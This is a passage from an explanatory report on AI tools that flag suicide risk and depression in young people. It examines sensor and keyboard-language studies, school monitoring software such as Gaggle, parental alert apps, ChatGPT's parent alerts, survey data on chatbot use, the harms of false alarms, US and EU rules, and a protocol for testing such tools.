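Even this test was not fully independent. The researchers split the 90 later pupils at random, adding 45 to the training data and testing the model on the other 45, so the training data probably included pupils from the same schools as the test. Accuracy could be lower still at a school with no pupils in the training data.

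A pupil's average latitude may help to explain the drop. It was among the sensor measurements most closely related to suicidal thoughts, with a correlation of 0.44. Living slightly further north in London is unlikely to affect a teenager's mental health, but latitude can indicate which school or neighbourhood a pupil comes from. If pupils at one of the three schools reported more suicidal thoughts, the model could use location as a shortcut, just as a brain-scan model can identify which hospital a scan came from.

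Adding sensor data to the pupils' own ratings made predictions somewhat more accurate. For suicidal thoughts, balanced accuracy was 62% with sensors alone, 71% with ratings alone and 77% with both. For insomnia, it was 44% with sensors alone, which is worse than guessing. But 36 of the 103 pupils did not allow the app to use any sensors, and by day 14 only 14 pupils were still giving ratings. A school would get little information from many of its pupils, possibly the ones it most needed to hear from.

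It is also unclear what a school would gain. The pupils answered the question about suicidal thoughts before they installed the app, so the model was estimating an answer they had already given. Asking the question again would take a few seconds. The model can't have learned to recognise pupils who hide suicidal thoughts, because the training data recorded any pupil who hid them on the questionnaire as having none.

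### What teenagers type

Teenagers message friends about things they may not tell an adult. In *Identifying suicide-related language in smartphone keyboard entries among high-risk adolescents*, Bloom, Treves and colleagues (2026) tested whether software can pick out phone entries about suicide. The data came from three studies whose participants agreed to have their typing recorded across all their apps, including messages and web searches. Two studies covered 465 adolescents aged 13 to 18 at raised risk of suicide, who typed more than 6 million entries. The third covered participants aged 8 to 16 at lower risk.

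The researchers built a lexicon, a list of words and phrases used to flag any entry containing one of them. They started from lists designed for crisis text lines and online mental healthcare and added slang and abbreviations that adolescents use. They compared the lexicon with GPT-4o mini, a small LLM from OpenAI, which they gave instructions and a few examples. Trained staff had labelled 171,468 entries from 22 of the high-risk adolescents and found that 749 (0.44%) were related to suicide.

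Both methods found 86% of those entries, but 57% of the lexicon's flags were correct, compared with 36% of GPT-4o mini's. That is roughly 490 false flags for the lexicon and 1,150 for GPT-4o mini. Both methods correctly left more than 98% of the unrelated entries unflagged, so the low shares of correct flags mainly reflect how rare the relevant entries were.

This result doesn't show that word lists are better than LLMs in general. The researchers had refined the lexicon on text typed by adolescents like these, while GPT-4o mini, which is far weaker than today's leading models, had only its instructions and examples. Bloom and colleagues suggest that training an LLM on adolescents' messages might improve it. A lexicon is still fast and cheap to run, and anyone can check which word caused a flag.

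In the younger group, the lexicon's F1 fell from 0.68 to 0.40. Only 34 of 54,221 entries (0.06%) were related to suicide, so a larger share of its flags were false. If the lexicon again found 86% of the relevant entries, only about a quarter of its flags were right. These figures are uncertain because the researchers had labelled entries from only 30 participants, but a school whose pupils are mostly at low risk should expect the share of correct flags to be closer to a quarter than to 57%.

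A correct flag also means only that an entry mentions suicide. In one of the high-risk studies, staff read all 8,247 entries that the lexicon had flagged and judged 4,399 (53%) to be related to suicide. Of these, about 20% were jokes or exaggeration, and others were about a friend, a celebrity or a television series. Only about 14.5% of the 4,399, or about 8% of all flagged entries, expressed the writer's own current suicidal thoughts or behaviour and seemed to be meant seriously.

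GPT-4o mini was poor at finding those eight. When the researchers asked it to pick out serious, current, first-person statements from the flagged entries, it found 65% of them, and 34% of the entries it picked were correct. It had particular trouble with "kms", short for "kill myself", which teenagers use both for minor frustrations and when they are in danger. Clinicians who read the serious entries also found it hard to judge the writer's intent without more context. The keyboard records only what its owner types, so neither the model nor the clinicians had the messages that an entry was answering.

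Distinguishing jokes from serious statements seems to matter. Adolescents with a history of suicidal thoughts or behaviour joked about suicide no more often than those without one, but their odds of typing a serious, current, first-person statement were about three times as high. For the simple lexicon's flags, the odds were only about a third higher. Filtering those flags with GPT-4o mini strengthened the link with past suicidal thoughts or behaviour, even though the filter made many mistakes.

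All these comparisons concern what had already happened to the adolescents. Prevention would require knowing whether typing changes shortly before a crisis, and Bloom and colleagues stress that nobody yet knows which kinds of language, if any, predict a crisis. *In their own words*, which presents case studies of adolescents' smartphone language before suicide-related hospital stays, notes that suicidal thoughts can rise and fall within a single day. A tool would therefore have to detect who is at risk and when. Case studies can't be used to estimate how many alerts would be right, and a young person may type nothing about suicide before an attempt.

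Forecasting low mood is a less drastic goal, and low mood is far more common. Columbia University Irving Medical Center's *Smartphones and Teen Depression* (2026) reports that LLMs can use teenagers' smartphone data to predict depressed moods emerging within days. The study's leader, Isaac Treves, who also worked on the lexicon, wants to build an app that analyses what teenagers type and nudges those at risk towards more positive thoughts. A mistaken nudge would do much less harm than a mistaken call to a parent, so the app could be useful even if many of its nudges were mistaken.

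The forecasts would still have to beat a simple guess based on each teenager's usual mood. When Fisher and colleagues analysed short texts by adolescents, much of their models' apparent success came from distinguishing generally unhappy participants from generally happy ones. An app that relied on this distinction would keep nudging the same few people, whether or not they were about to have a bad week.

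Any tool that reads teenagers' messages will also need frequent updates. Bloom and colleagues describe young people who know that software is monitoring them and use coded spellings such as "sewerslide" to avoid detection. A word list misses each new term until it is updated, and an LLM may not recognise terms that became common after its training. Some teenagers may stop writing about suicide on a monitored phone, or move to a less monitored platform. The software would then record fewer warning signs even if just as many teenagers were in danger, and some might lose a place where they had been asking friends for help.

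## Use with young people before validation

Thousands of American school districts already pay for software that scans what pupils type for signs of self-harm. Parents can buy similar software for a child's phone, OpenAI has built alerts for parents into ChatGPT, and many young people describe their symptoms to chatbots. The companies that make these products have published very little about how often their alerts are right, so most of the evidence comes from school records, journalists and a few surveys.

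### Software that scans school accounts

A school district gives a monitoring company access to pupils' school accounts, or installs the company's software on the laptops it lends out. The software scans emails, documents and web searches. When it finds something worrying, it sends school staff the pupil's name and the flagged text. *School-Based Online Surveillance of Youth* (O'Daffer, Liu and Bloss, 2025) recorded what 14 such companies stated on their websites in the first half of 2024. The table covers three of them.

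| | Gaggle | GoGuardian | Securly |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it scans | Google and Microsoft accounts, the learning platform Canvas, web browsing | Google and Microsoft accounts, web browsing | The same as Gaggle, plus social media |
| Pupils' own devices | Some activity | Not listed | Some activity |
| How it flags | AI | Automatically, by an unstated method | AI |
| Human reviewers | Not listed | Yes | Not listed |
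| Who can get an alert | School staff, and police "as needed" after hours | School staff | School staff, and parents through a separate platform |

Twelve of the 14 companies offered round-the-clock monitoring, at home as well as at school. Only six listed human reviewers who check alerts. Gaggle was not one of the six, although a news report in the AI Incident Database cites the company's claim that "trained safety professionals" look for false positives before a school sees anything. Pupils suing their district in Lawrence, Kansas, allege that outside contractors do this work.

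Fortune (2025) reports that about 1,500 school districts use Gaggle to monitor roughly 6 million students. In 2021, *Association of Online Risk Factors With Subsequent Youth Suicide-Related Behaviors* reported that more than 2,600 districts, with over 5 million children, used a competitor, Bark.

### What school records show

The companies don't publish their false-alarm rates, so outsiders can only calculate them where a school has kept its own count, as the Lawrence district did. *Schools are using AI to spy on students* (Lurye, 2025) reports that Gaggle sent the district more than 1,200 alerts in ten months. Officials judged almost two-thirds of them to be non-issues, including over 200 that came from homework. Just over a third were therefore worth someone's attention, but this figure covers every kind of alert, including those for nudity and violence, and school officials rather than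 clinicians made the judgement.

The number of alerts varies widely between other districts. *Schools use AI to monitor kids, hoping to prevent violence*, an investigation by the Associated Press and The Seattle Times, reports that nearly 2,200 pupils in Vancouver, Washington, about 10% of the district, had a Gaggle alert within a year. In Polk County, Florida, which has more than 100,000 pupils, Lurye reports that the school safety programme received nearly 500 alerts over four years, or roughly one a year for every 800 pupils. The Florida figure may include only alerts serious enough to reach school officers. Those alerts led to 72 involuntary psychiatric examinations, about one for every seven alerts. Nobody has reported how many of the 72 cases involved a child in real danger or whether the examinations helped.

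The companies themselves report much better results. According to the digital rights group EFF, Gaggle has told school districts that it saved 5,790 lives between 2018 and 2023, or about 1,000 a year, using a measure it designed itself. Roughly 7 in every 100,000 Americans aged 10 to 19 die by suicide each year, which would be about 420 among 6 million pupils. Even if Gaggle had monitored that many pupils from the start, their suicide risk would have to have been more than twice the usual rate for it to have prevented 1,000 suicides a year. Gaggle may also be counting lives saved from other dangers, or counting every serious alert as a life saved.

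The Independent, covering the same investigation, reported that no independent study has shown that this software lowers student suicide rates. Researchers at RAND, an American research organisation, wrote in TIME in 2024 that studies had not measured how many at-risk students the programs missed, or what happened to the students they flagged. School staff and healthcare providers described some successes to RAND, K-12 Dive reports, and Lawrence officials credit the software with detecting dozens of imminent threats of suicide or violence. But without a count of missed cases and a comparison with schools that don't use the software, these successes can't show how much it adds to what teachers, friends and counsellors would have noticed.

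A high false-alarm rate can be a reasonable design choice if trained people check the alerts. *Using Language Models to Detect Alarming Student Responses* (2023) describes a model that reads pupils' answers in online tests and sends a fixed percentage of them to human reviewers. Its developers try to include as many real cases as possible in that percentage, and accept a very large number of false positives. The reviewers, rather than the school, then remove the false alarms. If a company skips this step, it leaves the checking to a head teacher, who may have no training in assessing suicide risk.

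### Apps that alert parents, and mood apps

MMGuardian is an app that parents install on a child's phone. It uses AI to scan texts, social media and web browsing, and alerts the parent to possible suicide risk. The company sets it to be highly sensitive, so slang and messages about other people can also trigger it. The company has counted over 1.5 million cases of potential imminent suicide risk, but no independent researchers have tested how many were real.

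The best evidence on what happens after an alert comes from *Exploring Parents' Immediate Reactions to Digital Suicide Risk Alerts* (Burke, Bettis and colleagues, 2025), a survey of American parents soon after they received one. Of the 290 parents who completed most of the survey, 73 (25%) did not report any concern about their child after reading the alert. A screening question should already have excluded unconcerned parents, so parents probably dismiss more than 25% of all alerts.

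Of the other 217 parents, whom the researchers analysed, 69 (32%) first learned of a possible risk of suicide or self-harm from the alert. That is the strongest argument for such apps, although the study could not check whether those children were at risk. About three-quarters of parents asked their child directly about suicidal thoughts, and about a third took steps such as locking away potentially lethal items, which is an effective precaution. But 64% of the children were already receiving mental health care, and the parents had received an average of 15 such alerts since subscribing, so many of them already knew of a problem.

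In a study of Soluna, a mental health app for young people, staff called participants who gave any answer other than the safest one to questions about suicide or self-harm. *Psychological distress over time among adolescent Soluna users* reports that 140 participants, or 60%, triggered a call at the start. Staff could not reach 43 of them, and another 30 replied that the flag was a mistake. Staff assessed the other 67 and gave 51 a list of resources and 16 a safety plan. The flags came from a questionnaire with a very low threshold, so they don't measure the accuracy of AI. But the study shows that alerts create a lot of follow-up work, and that staff may be unable to reach nearly a third of the young people flagged.

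### Chatbots that detect distress

OpenAI introduced alerts for parents in ChatGPT in September 2025. Once a parent has linked their account to their teenager's, trained staff review conversations in which the software detects signs of possible self-harm and can notify the parent. *ChatGPT's 'Teen Mode' Is Unsafe for Students, Report Concludes* (Klein, October 2026) reported researchers' finding that ChatGPT did not tell parents about unsafe interactions in time. *ChatGPT's teen suicide safeguards failed to alert parents* (Chakarian, 2026) also describes alerts that did not arrive.

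OpenAI's own tests from October 2025 mostly concern the chatbot's replies. The company reported that GPT-5 responded as intended in 91% of a set of difficult conversations about suicide and self-harm. Parents can't learn from this figure how many dangerous conversations would lead to an alert, or how many alerts would be false.

*The Alongside Digital Wellness Program for Youth* describes a school chatbot, Alongside, that asks pupils to confirm the risks it detects. Software screens every message, and if it detects a risk, the chatbot asks the pupil whether it has understood correctly. If the pupil confirms a severe problem, they answer questions about how serious it is and get a crisis line number and help with a safety plan, and the system notifies school staff. If the pupil answers no, a member of the company's clinical team reads the chat within 24 hours. This review is sensible because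 a frightened pupil may deny a real risk, but 24 hours may be too long if the danger is immediate.

### Asking a chatbot for a diagnosis

A teenager can also ask a general chatbot whether they have depression or attention-deficit hyperactivity disorder. The question alone prompts the answer, which nobody else sees. The tests of LLM diagnosis described earlier used invented patients, hospital records and adult volunteers, and many of the models named a disorder when the evidence was insufficient. A teenager's message is likely to contain far less information than a hospital record and may leave out what a parent or teacher would have noticed.

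Survey estimates of how many young people use chatbots for emotional support vary widely. Neuroscience News' *One in Three Young Adults Turn to AI Chatbots* (2026) reports on a survey, led by Jon-Patrick Allem at Rutgers University, of 1,500 Americans. Health Tech World's *One in five young people rely on chatbots for health advice* (2026) covers two rounds of a RAND survey. The Youth Endowment Fund, a British charity that works to prevent youth violence, surveyed nearly 11,000 teenagers. The Jed Foundation's *New JED Research Shows Link Between Teens' AI Use, Suicidal Thoughts* (2026) covers American school students.

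| Survey | Who answered | What counted | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jed Foundation | Middle and high school students | Using AI when sad, stressed, lonely or overwhelmed | More than half |
| Rutgers | US adults aged 18 to 24 | Mental health support, ever | 34% |
| Rutgers | The same people | Mental health support, past month | 27% |
| Youth Endowment Fund | Ages 13 to 17, England and Wales | Support from a chatbot, past year | 25% |
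| RAND, early 2025 | Adolescents and young adults | Advice when sad, angry, nervous or stressed | 13% |
| RAND, November 2025 | Adolescents and young adults | The same | 19% |
| English survey, 2026 | Students in England | Using chatbots for support | 2.7% |

Nationality can't explain why the last figure is so low, because the Youth Endowment Fund found 25% among teenagers in England and Wales. The wording of the question probably matters more. Someone who asks ChatGPT how to deal with an argument might count that as getting advice when upset but not as mental health support, and might not mention it when asked where they had sought help. The period matters too, as the two Rutgers figures show, and RAND's figure rose by about half within a year. Online panels may also attract heavier users of technology than surveys conducted in schools. Anyone planning a service should use the figure from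 the question closest to what they need to know, rather than an average.

In the Rutgers survey, people who had used a chatbot for support in the past month were more likely to have significant symptoms of depression and anxiety. They were also more likely to talk to friends and family, but no more likely to see a professional. The survey can't show whether chatbots worsen symptoms, since people who feel worse have more reason to use them. Alex Russell, one of the researchers, wants clinicians to ask young patients about their chatbot use.

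### How an alert can do harm

Most false alarms probably end with an awkward conversation. One pupil in Vancouver had to see the principal over a mildly violent scene in a short story. A former Lawrence pupil told Lurye that she was flagged for editing a friend's college essay that contained the words "mental health". A counsellor in Vancouver welcomed even minor alerts because they gave her a reason to meet pupils she didn't know.

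Some false alarms have had much worse results. In Tennessee, a 13-year-old whose friends had teased her about her tan replied with an offensive joke about killing Mexicans. Gaggle flagged it, and police arrested her that morning. According to her family, officers strip-searched her and kept her in a cell overnight, and a court later ordered house arrest and a psychological evaluation. The alert concerned violence, but the same software also scans for self-harm and is just as likely to miss the context there. Gaggle's chief executive told Lurye that the school had not used the product as intended.

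An alert can also reveal private information, such as a student's sexuality or gender identity. Newsday reports that Vancouver's records potentially revealed to school officials that at least six students were gay, transgender or struggling with their gender. In Durham, North Carolina, an LGBTQ+ advocate reported that a self-harm alert had led to a student being outed to their family. If the family is hostile, the alert could put the student in more danger.

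Being told about a risk may affect a young person. *Early interventions for self-harm among children and young people* describes a proposal by the psychologists Foulkes and Andrews that adolescents can mistake mild or passing distress for a disorder, and that this label can change how they see themselves and make their symptoms worse. The evidence for this is indirect. In a trial of mindfulness lessons with 8,376 pupils at 84 British schools, pupils who had the lessons did slightly worse on five secondary measures, including hyperactivity and emotional symptoms as rated by teachers. The trial shows that a well-meant programme given to everyone can have small harmful effects, but it did not test risk scores.

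The absence of an alert can falsely reassure teachers and parents, just as it can clinicians. A pupil may write about suicide only on a phone and a personal account that the school's software doesn't monitor. Nobody has measured how often adults overlook a pupil for this reason, partly because schools record alerts but have no list of the pupils the software missed.

A correct alert may achieve little if no care follows. Benjamin Boudreaux, who worked on the RAND research, told The Independent that issuing more alerts won't improve suicide prevention in a school without enough counsellors. Referral elsewhere may not help either. Cherwell reports that only 55.5% of surveyed young people who had used England's specialist mental health services for children and adolescents found them helpful. An involuntary examination in response to an alert can be harmful. Sam Boyd, a lawyer at the Southern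 Poverty Law Center, told Lurye that many children remember theirs as traumatic.

Finally, young people who know about monitoring may stop writing honestly. The Washington Post reported, in an article listed by the AI Incident Database, that pupils at a Kansas high school pause over emails and class presentations and ask each other, "Will this get Gaggled?" About a quarter of the parents in Burke and colleagues' study thought the alert had damaged their child's trust in them, although 62% thought it had improved the relationship overall. The researchers didn't ask the children. A child who feels spied on may be less willing to tell a parent about suicidal thoughts next time, and the parent would then lose a better source of information than the software.

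### The case for looking early

These harms have to be weighed against the harm of leaving mental illness undetected. About a fifth of American high school students report having seriously considered suicide. Only a minority of young people with significant symptoms seek professional help. Burke and colleagues cite research in which 35% to 43% of young people with a history of self-harm or suicidal thoughts had never told a parent. Young people are more likely to tell friends than parents, but friends may not know what to do.

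Schools that wait for pupils to ask for help will therefore miss many who need it. Monitoring software has found problems that pupils might not have told an adult about. In Vancouver, it alerted staff when a student asked a search engine why her boyfriend hit her. *Multidisciplinary perspectives on personalised prevention in youth mental health* (2025) argues that adolescence is a good time to intervene early and that AI could help, but acknowledges that current AI does not close the gap in care.

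AI monitoring is only one way to detect mental illness early, however. A school could openly ask every pupil to fill in a short questionnaire, with counsellors ready to respond, or spend the same money on another counsellor. The need for early detection is a good reason to test these options against each other, but it doesn't show that scanning private writing is the best one.

### What young people think of risk scores

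In a King's College London study, *'It is just a prediction; it's, like, not fact'*, Higson-Sweeney, Peycheva and Breedvelt (2026) interviewed 25 people in the UK aged 16 to 25 about tools that predict depression and anxiety. The interviews lasted 22 minutes on average. Fourteen participants had experienced a mental health condition, but the study excluded anyone in acute distress.

Participants were open to the idea. Some thought a high score could prompt someone to seek help or confirm that their difficulties were real, and that a low score might be a relief. But they worried that a high score could make a person watch themselves anxiously and so bring about what it predicted. One pointed out that low risk "doesn't mean no risk", and another said that being labelled low-risk during a bad time would encourage him to dismiss his feelings.

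Almost all participants worried about privacy, including what an employer might do with a score. They were more comfortable with the use of medical records than phone data, though some suspected phone data would give a more accurate result. They also wanted to choose whether to take part and what support to accept. Most wanted a professional to confirm the score and discuss the options with them, and one objected to learning by email that they should go to therapy.

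School monitoring often works in the opposite way, since pupils may not know it is happening and can rarely refuse. The interviews can't show how common these views are. Nobody under 16 took part, so researchers still need to ask the younger pupils whom schools monitor. The participants were also discussing hypothetical tools, and people who had received a real alert, correct or not, might feel differently.

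### The rules in December 2026

In the United States, software is a medical device if its maker intends it to diagnose, treat or prevent disease, and the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) judges that intent mainly by what the company claims. The maker of an app sold to diagnose depression in teenagers would normally need the FDA's permission to market it. A company might avoid this requirement by selling a similar model for general wellness or "student safety". The law exempts software that only encourages a healthy lifestyle, and a school safety product may make no medical claim.

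Another exemption covers some software that advises health professionals, provided they can check the basis for its advice. It doesn't cover tools that advise patients or parents, but the FDA chooses not to enforce its rules against some low-risk products, such as symptom checkers that list possible conditions and advise when to see a doctor. General chatbots are not sold as diagnostic tools, and Neuroscience News describes them as largely unregulated as medical devices.

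The European Union's AI Act has banned AI that infers people's emotions in schools and workplaces since February 2025, except for medical or safety reasons. The ban applies to inferences from biometric data, such as a face, a voice or a heartbeat. A school therefore can't use a camera to work out which pupils are sad, but the ban doesn't cover software that reads their essays. Guidelines from the European Commission limit the medical exception to genuine therapeutic uses, such as approved medical devices, and give detecting depression in schools as an example of a use that remains banned.

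The Act also sets duties for high-risk systems, including tests of accuracy, good-quality data and human oversight. An amendment has postponed these duties, as The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). They will apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in the Act, which include emotion recognition where it is legal, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that already need safety approval, such as many medical devices. The listed uses in education concern admissions, assessment and cheating in tests, so software that scans pupils' writing for self-harm may not count as high-risk, though data protection law still applies to it.

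Rules on consent give teenagers less say than the young people in Higson-Sweeney and colleagues' study wanted. American law requires online services to get a parent's consent before collecting personal data from a child under 13, but a school can give consent on the parents' behalf for educational services. O'Daffer and colleagues note that schools can also legally share identifiable student information with contractors who do the school's work. A 15-year-old may therefore have no say. In the EU, children can consent to an online service's use of their data from the age of 16, or from 13 in some countries that have lowered the limit, but a school may rely on a different legal basis and not ask for consent. O'Daffer and colleagues suggest requiring pupils or parents to opt in before a company monitors anyone outside school hours.

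### How to test a tool for a school or youth clinic

Testing should start with a written statement of what the tool is for. *Streamlining IRB review of AI human subjects research (AIHSR)*, a framework for research ethics committees, gives an example of such a statement for a model that estimates high school students' risk of suicidal thoughts. Only counsellors would use the model, and they could overrule it. If a student's score was high, a counsellor would discreetly explain to the student what had contributed to it. The score would stay out of the student's official record, and nobody could use it for discipline.

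Researchers should then test the unchanged model in schools that supplied none of its training data, using clinical interviews as the reference standard. They need to interview some pupils whom the tool did not flag. Suppose a tool flags 100 of 2,000 pupils, and interviews find that 30 of the 100 are at risk, a positive predictive value of 30%. The researchers also interview 190 of the other 1,900, chosen at random, and find eight at risk. That suggests the tool missed about 80 pupils and found 30 out of roughly 110, a sensitivity of 27%. A school that followed up only the alerts would not have detected any of the missed pupils. The estimate is rough because, by chance alone, the number missed could be anywhere between about 40 and 150, so a useful test would need several schools.

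These results should be broken down by age, sex, ethnicity, first language and disability, because a good average can hide a group whose slang or schoolwork triggers constant false alarms. The tool should also have to do better than a short questionnaire given to the same pupils, because otherwise the school has no reason to read their messages.

The next step is to run the tool on live data without showing its scores to school staff, as Vanderbilt did with its suicide risk model for adults. The researchers can then see how many alerts arrive each week and at what hours. Because they can't leave a child in crisis without help, a separate clinical team has to read the most serious alerts and act on them.

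A small pilot can then show whether staff can keep up with the alerts. Researchers should record how long staff take to reach each pupil, how many pupils get care, and how often an alert leads to a call to parents or the police. They should also ask pupils, including those who were never flagged, whether they have changed what they write or whom they confide in. Before the pilot starts, the school needs to agree on a rule for when to stop it.

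Only a controlled trial can show whether the tool helps. Schools could start using it at different times, in random order, and keep the same number of counsellors throughout. Suicide is too rare to be the main outcome, but the trial could measure suicide attempts, which 9% of American high school students report, according to Burke and colleagues. To have a good chance of detecting a fall from 9% to 7%, a trial that assigned pupils individually would need about 2,900 in each group. A trial that assigned whole schools would need several times as many pupils, because those at the same school tend to be similar.

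A youth clinic could follow the same steps with some changes. It can use its own diagnostic assessments as the reference standard, provided clinicians make them without seeing the tool's score. If the tool forecasts illness, the clinic also has to follow its patients for the whole forecast period, including those who move to adult services at 18. Both schools and clinics would need to repeat the accuracy test at regular intervals and whenever the company changes the model.
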